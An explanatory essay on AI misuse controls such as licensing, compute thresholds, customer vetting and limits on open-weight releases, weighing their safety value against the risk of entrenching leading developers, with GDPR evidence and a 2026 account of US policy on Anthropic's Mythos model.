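# AI misuse controls, the entrenchment of leading developers and the concentration of power

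## Two dangers: misuse by outsiders and abuse by those in control

Controls on the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, government orders and company policies meant to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would use them to do harm. They include licences for powerful models, legal duties triggered by a set amount of computing power, identity checks on customers, and limits on publishing models for anyone to download. Critics object that the same controls shield the leading companies and tie them to the state. They warn that the controls could give a few people power that courts, elections, rivals and the public can no longer check.

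Both concerns arose over one family of models in 2026. That April, Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own code before attackers found them. Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested part of the claim by pooling about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and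 judged the model a major advance in turning a known weakness into a working attack.

The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports Anthropic's warning that a public release of Mythos could greatly lower the skill an attacker needs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a general release would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. It gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this capable.

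The restriction kept the model from criminals, but also from nearly everyone else. Anthropic decided who had access until the US government intervened. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Two weeks later, selected organisations were regaining access to Mythos with official permission, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

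The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also chose its customers, later releasing GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted security customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

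### Two meanings of "misuse"

Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that people use "misuse" for two different threats, and that each needs its own analysis and remedies.

One danger is misuse by outsiders, in which people who are weak today and have no control over how a model is built gain the means to do enormous damage. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made a serious effort to produce biological weapons and failed. A similar group might succeed with advice from a sufficiently capable AI system. The threat is grave only where the capability is offence-dominant, meaning that it makes attack easier than defence even when both sides have it.

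People disagree about whether finding software flaws favours attackers over defenders. A model that finds a flaw also lets the owner fix it, and in principle a persistent defender could eventually fix them all. In practice repair is slower than discovery, and Anthropic itself names verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in the pilot programme counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic did not publish how many had been fixed. If attackers have the advantage only until repairs catch up, that is a good reason to give defenders a head start, but a much weaker one for keeping the model closed indefinitely.

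The other threat is abuse by those in control: people who already hold power use AI to escape the checks on it. A head of government might use it to carry out a coup against his own constitution, or to run surveillance on a scale that no human staff could manage. The chief executive of an AI company might use systems that nobody else has to gain a position from which no one could remove him. What matters here is an advantage that others lack, whether or not attack is cheap. Spreading a capability widely can therefore worsen the danger from outsiders and ease the danger from those in control, and locking it up can do the reverse. (How a lead in AI might turn into unchecked power is a long argument of its own.)

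The usual safeguards do little against abuse by those in control, because they restrict customers and the developer operates them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters (separate programs that screen what a user types and what the model returns), and decide who may have an account. The developer's own staff can use a version without the refusals or rewrite the filter. A government that gets the model by contract or by order can ask for the same version. Protecting the model from theft matters a great deal against foreign spies but does not help against people who are entitled to use it.

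Reliable refusals can also help to check abuse by those in control of a model. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a seizure of power, an executive who wants that help must ask for the unrestricted version, and the company can require several signatures and a record for such requests. However, the executive may be able to change that procedure. Much abuse of power also looks like ordinary administration, so a ministry that uses an authorised tool to keep files on dissidents may never type anything that a filter would catch.

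Limits on use can still sometimes restrain a government. The Decoder describes a legal fight in which the US Department of Defense classed Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it out of contracts because the company wanted to keep its models out of mass surveillance and autonomous drones. The limit obstructed the department, but it lasted only as long as the company was willing to accept the consequences, and it left the decision with a private firm. To counter abuse by those in control, Shlegeris instead proposes more public knowledge of what goes on inside the companies and security against their insiders. He complains that people defend work on misuse by pointing to terrorists, then talk as if the same work also dealt with abuse by those in control.

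### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Controls aimed at outsiders have drawbacks even apart from the question of power. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, observe that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They define misuse broadly, as any intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which includes use by governments as well as criminals.

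They propose to judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio measures how well the restriction tells the two apart:

(share of misuses it catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake) × (its average effect on a misuse it touches ÷ its average effect on a use it touches)

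(At one point their wording inverts this second ratio, but the formula has misuse in the numerator.) The product equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile when the product is above 1.

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the result is. Suppose that one request in 10,000 to a flaw-finding model is malicious, and that a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. A filter that blocks 80 per cent of malicious requests and 5 per cent of honest ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 16. The product is 1.6, so the filter is worth having. If it blocks 10 per cent of honest requests, the product falls to 0.8 and the filter does more harm than good. Closing the model to everybody has a Targetedness Ratio of 1, so it makes sense only if the harm from misuse would outweigh all the benefits. A vetted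 list can be short and still do well if the organisations on it account for most of the benefit. Anthropic's choice of partners follows that logic. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on capabilities as a blunt tool because they take effect long before any harm occurs. They would generally rather limit the damage afterwards or punish the culprit. They favour restricting a capability where those later steps fail, where the possible harm is very large, or where a restriction can target the misuse specifically. Chemical and biological weapons come closest to meeting all three conditions. Phishing emails fall short on the third, since a fraudulent message can look much like a marketing message.

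The formula adds up what people do with a model but leaves out who ends up with power over whom. One could count changes in power as a side effect of the restriction, as Anderljung and Hazell do with academics who lose access and can no longer scrutinise the strongest systems, but it is hard to see how to quantify them. The formula also takes the attacker's alternatives as given. Restricting one company's model prevents little harm if the attacker can get something just as good elsewhere, and whether they can depends on the state of the industry.

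### Few developers, a short lead and falling costs

There are only a few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, though the exact number depends on where one draws the line. In the model table that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 analysis, most of the top scores on its index of general capability went to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, all American or American-owned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 points.

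The nearest alternatives were open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and developers of open-weight models publish the weights for others to download, run and modify. One Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152 on the same index. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points.

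The estimated gap is a little longer in cybersecurity. An October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also examined GLM-5.2 and called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, which is compatible with a gap of half a year at the present pace. Benchmarks don't cover models that developers keep for internal use, so the gap between what a leading company has and what the public can download may be larger than any of these figures.

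With a lead of that length, access limits give defenders a temporary head start on repairs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that advances in open models are a reason to stop arguing about who gets Mythos. That goes too far, since half a year of repairs is useful to a bank or a water company. Anthropic never claimed the limits would do more than this, and it expected many rivals to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. But the time is useful only if the repairs reach people. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

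The AI capability needed for a given harm also takes less computing power each year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year earlier or less. GPT-4 (March 2023) took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), an open-weight Chinese model, took about a fifth as much and scored 146. Some harms don't require a frontier model at all. In 2021, two researchers reversed the setting that steered a drug-discovery program away from toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic, including some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anyone who wanted the substances would still have had to make them.

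### Four instruments and where they bite

Rules can apply to an AI system at four stages: the supply of chips and cloud computing, training, release, and use.

Under a licensing law, a company needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model, depending on which step the law covers.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, such as testing a model or reporting on it. The threshold applies at training, and a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will exceed it.

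Know-your-customer rules require a provider to verify who its customers are and to refuse or report some of them. The rules apply before training starts for sellers of chips and cloud computing, and at the point of use for companies that sell access to a finished model. Vetted programmes such as Glasswing are a voluntary version of the same idea at the point of use.

Limits on open-weight models restrict or delay the publication of weights. Release is the last point at which these limits can work, because a developer cannot recall published weights and the people who download them can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code switched off the safety filter.

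Each of these instruments also requires the companies it covers to spend time and money, and the same amount is a heavier burden on a newcomer than on an established company.

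## How a safety rule becomes a barrier to entry

The critics' argument starts from that unequal burden. In economics, a barrier to entry is a cost to newcomers that makes entering a market less worthwhile, and an incumbent is a company already established when a rule takes effect. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that well-meaning guardrails "double as moats" for incumbents. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) likewise argues that licences for chatbots harm competition, though its concern is false or offensive text, not weapons. Some critics add that incumbents steer the rules on purpose, but the economic argument does not depend on this.

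Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A rule against misuse costs small developers more, in proportion to their means, than it costs large ones.
2. The extra cost leaves fewer developers able to build competitive models.
3. With fewer such developers, power becomes more concentrated, so that courts, elections, rivals and the public can no longer check the people who hold it.
4. The misuse that the rule prevents does not outweigh that concentration of power.

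The critics need all four premises to conclude that the rule does more harm than good. Establishing only the first shows that the rule is unfair to small firms, as most paperwork is. The first two premises are ordinary economic questions, and researchers have measured how other rules affect small firms and competition.

### The condition for entry

A developer deciding whether to build a model compares what it expects to earn with what it must spend. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used this comparison to model the market for phone apps, and it fits AI models as well. Let V be the profit a developer expects from selling a model, after the cost of running it for customers but before the cost of creating it. Let T be the cost of training and K the cost of complying with the rule. The developer goes ahead only if

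V > T + K

Without the rule, a project would need only V > T, so the rule stops only the projects whose expected profit lies between T and T + K.

As a hypothetical example of who falls into that gap, suppose that testing, documentation, security and legal advice cost $10 million per model, whatever the model's size.

| | Large training run | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost (T) | $1 billion | $5 million |
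| Compliance cost (K) | $10 million | $10 million |
| K as a share of T | 1% | 200% |
| Expected profit needed to go ahead | $1.01 billion | $15 million |

Now suppose that expected profits are spread evenly between zero and $2 billion for possible large projects, and between zero and $20 million for possible small ones. The rule then stops 1 per cent of the large projects that would otherwise have gone ahead and two-thirds of the small ones.

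The result depends on K being the same for every firm. Some costs grow with the size of the business, so they fall more evenly on large and small firms. Identity checks, for instance, have a cost per customer, and a more capable model takes longer to test. A law can also exempt developers below a set amount of computing power or revenue, which reduces K to zero for them.

A rule also affects existing models and planned ones differently. The owner of an existing model, who has already spent T and cannot recover it, will keep the model on the market if its remaining profit exceeds K. In the small-project example, an existing model with $12 million of remaining profit stays on the market because K is $10 million. A new project that expects the same $12 million never starts, because it would have to cover both T and K, which total $15 million. The rule thus leads to entrenchment, meaning that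 an incumbent's position becomes harder to challenge, even when every firm faces the same compliance cost.

Delay reduces V because models lose value quickly as rivals release better ones. Suppose that a model earns money at a steady rate for 24 months until something better replaces it, and that an approval procedure takes up the first six. The developer loses a quarter of its expected earnings. If the developer of the $1 billion model had expected to earn $1.4 billion, it now expects $1.05 billion, which barely covers its costs. The $350 million loss is 35 times the compliance bill. A small developer loses the same fraction, but a start-up with one product must pay its staff through the six months with nothing to sell, while Google has income from its other businesses.

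Legal uncertainty means the developer doesn't know K in advance. Penalties add to the problem when the maximum fine can't fall below a fixed amount. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a fine can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a revenue of €500 million, so the maximum is 4 per cent for any larger company. Below that level, the share rises as revenue falls, and a company with revenue of €5 million could in theory owe four years' revenue. Regulators can fine far less than the maximum, but an investor has to allow for it.

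### Raising rivals' costs

A rule that raises every firm's costs can leave some firms better off. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They contrasted raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to take that loss, because the rivals cut their output at once. The firm can then charge more or sell more straight away, even if no rival leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation as one way to raise rivals' costs, and they observe that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

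Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals, each of which sells until the cost of one more unit equals the market price. Customers whom the fringe does not serve buy from the dominant firm. If a measure raises the fringe's cost per extra unit, the fringe supplies less at any given price, and the dominant firm can sell its old quantity at a higher price. The measure pays if that price rise is larger than the rise in the dominant firm's own average cost. With the dominant firm's output held constant, the price rise is

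(rise in rivals' cost per extra unit) × s ÷ (s + d)

Here s is the extra output rivals would supply if the price rose by a dollar, and d is the amount customers would stop buying. Suppose a rule adds $10 a unit to the rivals' costs and $2 to the dominant firm's. If s is 3 and d is 1, the price rises by $7.50 and the dominant firm gains $5.50 a unit. If s is 1 and d is 9, because customers can easily do without the product, the price rises by only $1 and the dominant firm loses $1 a unit. The tactic therefore works best when customers have no good substitute.

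Three years later, the same economists generalised the model in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986). They found that raising rivals' costs can lower the price, increase the rivals' profits, and even leave society as a whole better off, for example when production moves from high-cost firms to a low-cost one. Showing that a rule raises rivals' costs is therefore not enough to show that it does harm.

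The theory also doesn't fit AI exactly. A developer pays for safety testing once per model, however many people use it, so testing doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer or give rivals that stay in business a reason to cut output or raise prices. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the theory had dealt mainly with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost helps an incumbent only if it drives a rival out or keeps a newcomer away, so the question is again whether V exceeds T + K. Identity checks fit the theory better, because their cost recurs with each customer.

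*Predation through Regulation*, a study of American workplace-safety and environmental rules, describes two ways a regulated firm can gain an advantage over its rivals. A rule may cost some firms more than others even if regulators apply it evenly, or regulators may enforce it unevenly. The first applies readily to AI. A law requiring developers to test their models and vet their customers would add little cost for a company that already does both, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a newcomer would have to set up both the testing and the vetting.

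### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Controls on AI misuse are too recent to have produced much evidence of this kind, so people on both sides look to the GDPR. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It limits what organisations of any size, wherever they are based, may do with information about people in the EU.

Venture investment in EU start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares deals in the two groups from 2014 to 2019. Relative to the American group, the number of monthly EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent and the sums invested by 13.15 per cent. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98 per cent and the sums they invested by 4.50 per cent, but neither fall was statistically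 significant. The falls were largest for new and data-related companies.

The paper attributes part of this to uncertainty. Courts had not yet tested the law's general principles, so start-ups could not be sure which products complied. Many of the large platforms they relied on announced their own plans only around the deadline. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, an earlier paper by three of the same economists, found much weaker effects in the two years between the law's passage and its enforcement.

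The figures need some discounting. If money that left Europe went to American start-ups, the comparison group gained what the European group lost, and the gap between them overstates the damage. American investors also adapted, and joint deals with European partners became about 37 per cent more likely. The 2025 study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and an organisation called Data Catalyst supported two of its four authors.

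Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent. Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, so the law kept out successful apps as well as failures. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 percent in the long run.

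They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens, 48 per cent of additional costs and 36 per cent of not knowing the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had already given up. However, the GDPR covers so many apps around the world that the researchers had trouble finding unaffected ones to compare, so other changes in the app store during those years may account for part of the fall. Besides raising costs, the law cut income, which a safety test does not do to an AI company. Among developers who earned money from advertising, 38 per cent reported that their revenue had declined.

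A fall in the number of small firms does not necessarily increase the largest firms' market share. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured how concentration changed among the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and social media buttons. The researchers visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as users in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites' use of suppliers had dropped by 15 per cent, and market concentration, roughly the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of the business, had risen by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

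This happened because websites chose which suppliers to drop and tended to keep the biggest, perhaps because those offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Small suppliers did not go bankrupt within a week. Something similar could happen with AI even if compliance were free, because a hospital that fears liability may prefer a supplier its regulator already knows.

By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 per cent above its starting point. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, cites the 17 per cent rise as evidence that small and medium-sized firms are worse placed, but that figure is for a single week. Johnson and colleagues warn that the return to normal is also hard to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, and the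 researchers had no clean comparison group to separate that growth from the effect of the law. European regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so firms may have relaxed in 2018 when the penalties they expected did not come.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024), a later study that did have a comparison group, followed 294 online publishers for 32 months. It found that the number of trackers rose everywhere, but rose less on the sites that the law covered. Those sites ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 14.79 per cent less than they would otherwise have had. The law was therefore still limiting tracking after the apparent rebound, but it is unclear whether its effect on concentration also lasted. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) detected no large change in how trackers were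 distributed across apps in Britain's Play Store. Trackers belonging to Google's parent company became slightly more common and those of Facebook and Twitter less common, but these changes had no clear link to the law.

These studies support premise 1 well for a law that reaches everyone. They support premise 2 only in part. The GDPR kept many small firms from starting, but the evidence that the market leaders gained a lasting advantage is confined to advertising. An AI rule that applied to every developer of every model would resemble the GDPR. We can infer little from the drop in new apps about a rule limited to a handful of the largest models, because such a rule would not resemble the GDPR.

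### Forecasts for the EU's AI Act

The best-known cost figures for the EU's AI law are forecasts from 2021, when the European Commission proposed it. They cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants, and not frontier models. Drawing on a study it had commissioned, the Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation counts large technology companies among its donors, estimated that compliance could cost a business with a turnover of €10 million up to €400,000.

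Much of the difference comes from the cost of setting up a quality-management system, the internal procedures a company uses to document and check its work. The think tank counted this fixed cost in full, but a company that already has such procedures, as many makers of medical devices do, would not pay it again. Each estimate also supported its sponsor's position, since the Commission wanted to pass the law and the technology companies had reason to dislike it. Neither estimate gives a value of K that can be used in the condition for a frontier developer, but even the higher one is a small fraction of the $10 million in the worked example.

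### Chips, capital, data and distribution

Defenders of the controls reply that the frontier had room for only a few firms before anybody regulated it. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that the cost of computing alone has turned the market for the most advanced models into an oligopoly, a market with few sellers. They describe the United States, where most of those sellers are based, as having little or no oversight of AI. They estimate that training such a model takes close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and that answering the public's questions at OpenAI's scale would require $3.6 billion worth of chips. Their inputs for the second figure are slightly inconsistent, but any plausible version comes to billions of dollars. A $10 million compliance bill is small by comparison.

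Few developers own that much hardware, and most rent it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) puts Amazon's share of the global cloud computing market in early 2024 at 31 per cent, Microsoft's at 24 per cent and Google's at 11 per cent. The three firms still held roughly two-thirds of the market in January 2026, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). All three build AI models of their own, so a newcomer often rents its hardware from a competitor.

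Corrigan adds three more chokepoints: data, access to existing models, and distribution through app stores, office software and devices. Google has a strong position in all three. Anthropic trains its own models but relies largely on other companies for computing and distribution.

OpenAI's history shows how these pressures work on a newcomer. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had more than 100 million users by January 2023, well ahead of much larger companies. Serving them cost an estimated $700,000 a day, and the company had almost no income. That month it accepted $10 billion from Microsoft in cash and computing credits. In return it made Microsoft its only cloud provider, licensed its models to Microsoft, and promised it 75 per cent of profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment and 49 per cent after that. A shortage of capital and chips was enough, without any safety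 rule, to tie even a newcomer this successful to an incumbent.

Rivals with good models also find it hard to earn money from them. Brookings cites research by economists at MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. If so, closed models earn roughly six times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. Open-weight models are often cheaper and only a few months behind, yet they earn about 4 per cent of the revenue. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, in which applications come to depend on one supplier's model and are costly to move. The revenue figure may understate how much people use open models, since anyone can download one and run it privately without paying. Even so, it suggests that releasing a capable new model is not enough to weaken the leaders' hold on the market.

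The reply is convincing for a rule that covers only the largest training runs, which in the worked example stops about one large project in a hundred. But such a rule can do harm even if other causes explain most of the concentration. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Losing one of fifty equal firms raises this score from 200 to 204, while losing one of five raises it from 2,000 to 2,500. A rule that deters a serious challenger therefore does more damage where only a few developers remain, although there is also less likely to be a challenger to deter.

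Falling training costs weaken the reply further, because it assumes that training will always cost far more than compliance. A given level of ability gets cheaper to reach each year. If matching a certain model costs $100 million today and $20 million in a couple of years, while compliance stays at $10 million, compliance rises from 10 per cent of the training cost to 50 per cent. A compliance cost that was trivial when only the largest companies could build such a model then becomes a large part of what keeps others out, unless the law stops covering such models as they become ordinary.

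Higher costs do not always keep a determined rival out, either. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which is a far greater burden than paperwork. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the usual training and running costs. Corrigan likewise thinks the restrictions forced DeepSeek to find a cheaper method, and that American developers did not anticipate it because they had all followed the same expensive approach. A start-up without DeepSeek's money and engineers might have closed under the same restrictions.

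## Licensing and approval before release

In the worked example, a six-month approval procedure cost the developer 35 times as much as the compliance bill. People who argue about licensing AI usually mean this kind of approval, but they also use "licensing" for rules that involve no waiting. The word covers at least five different rules, which differ in what they could prevent.

### Five rules called licensing

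Registration requires a developer to tell an authority that it is training, or has trained, a model above a certain size. Registration alone does not prevent training or release, but the authority learns which companies to watch, and a court can punish a company that hid a model.

Mandatory testing without a veto requires the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to let outsiders test it, and to report the results. The developer may then release the model whatever the tests found, so the rule does not stop a company that is willing to take the risk. It can prevent a release that the developer would have regretted, because some dangers are found only by testing. It can also make a reckless release expensive, since a victim who sued could use the report as evidence.

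Under model approval, a developer cannot legally release a model until an authority has examined and approved it. Drug regulation works this way. If tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the authority could refuse approval until the developer fixed the problem. The model would still be on the developer's servers, though, where a spy could steal it and the developer's own staff could use it.

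A developer licence covers a company rather than its individual products. The authority checks the company's security, staff and procedures, and a company that passes may release models without seeking approval for each one, much as a licensed bank may grant loans. This could keep out careless companies but might miss a dangerous model released by a careful company. The authority also gains a severe sanction, because withdrawing the licence stops all of the company's work at once.

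Under training approval, a large training run may not begin without permission. It is the only rule on the list that can prevent a dangerous model from being created, and so the only one that protects against misuse by thieves and insiders as well as customers. The drawback is that the authority must decide before there is a model to test, so it has to rely on the planned amount of computing, the company's safety plans and the behaviour of earlier models.

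Registration and testing without a veto are not licensing in the strict sense, because the developer does not need permission. They are the cheapest options for a newcomer. In the entry condition V > T + K, registration adds almost nothing to the compliance cost K, and testing adds a moderate amount. Model approval adds delay, which lowers the expected profit V. A developer licence is a cost per company, so a company with ten models can spread it over all ten, while a start-up with one cannot. Training approval also causes delay, but a refusal comes before the developer has spent most of the training cost T. An investor might well prefer a regulator that refuses early to one that refuses a finished model.

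### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could also revoke licences. He said new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. His suggestion was closest to a developer licence, though he left most of the details open.

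Two months later Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them employees of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why ordinary product law might not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly including licences to release the most capable models or even to develop them. They also warned that licensing could centralise control over the technology and that the industry could capture the regulator, risks that critics would press.

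*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, turned the idea into a procedure for only the largest projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador took drug and aircraft regulation as precedents. He also listed difficulties, including deciding what makes a model ready for release, designing experiments that reliably show it, and letting harmless models leave the process early to spare them the burden.

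The best-known objection came from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more people could do it without a licence. Licensing would also leave the market to fewer companies, and a flaw in one company's model would affect everyone who depended on it. Their later AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It argues that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity.

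They were right about cost, and an American licence would not bind the Chinese developers of open-weight models. But the few companies that reach a new capability first are easy to find, and a licence could give defenders the same temporary head start as Anthropic's voluntary limits on Mythos. Whether a few months' head start justifies a permanent licensing authority depends on how much damage an attacker could do in those months, and Kapoor and Narayanan disagree sharply about that with the people who proposed licences.

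### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, objecting to "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

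The order set up a voluntary review for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the accounting firm EY. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the developer then releases the model only to "trusted partners", whom it selects with the government. General release can therefore come more than 30 days after the review begins.

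Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the clause that rules out licensing, under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The order therefore gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and EY thinks mandatory preclearance would probably need one. The clause also leaves the government's other powers in place, and ten days after the order the government used a separate directive to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models.

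The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* calls the order "largely toothless". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, instead calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The legal text supports the first description, but some later events support the second.

The administration finished its framework for the reviews by early August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις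 OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which relays a Politico report based on unnamed sources. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a group of American organisations.

A company can legally refuse such a request, but one that sells to the government and has seen what happened to Anthropic in June has good reason to agree. An informal veto may be worse for newcomers than a formal one because, unlike an applicant for a published licence, a developer facing a secret framework does not know what it must show, cannot challenge a refusal in court and cannot estimate K. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Center for Democracy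 and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the rules. So far the complaint concerns unequal access to information. No newcomer is known to have given up a model because of the review, and few newcomers train models strong enough to come under it.

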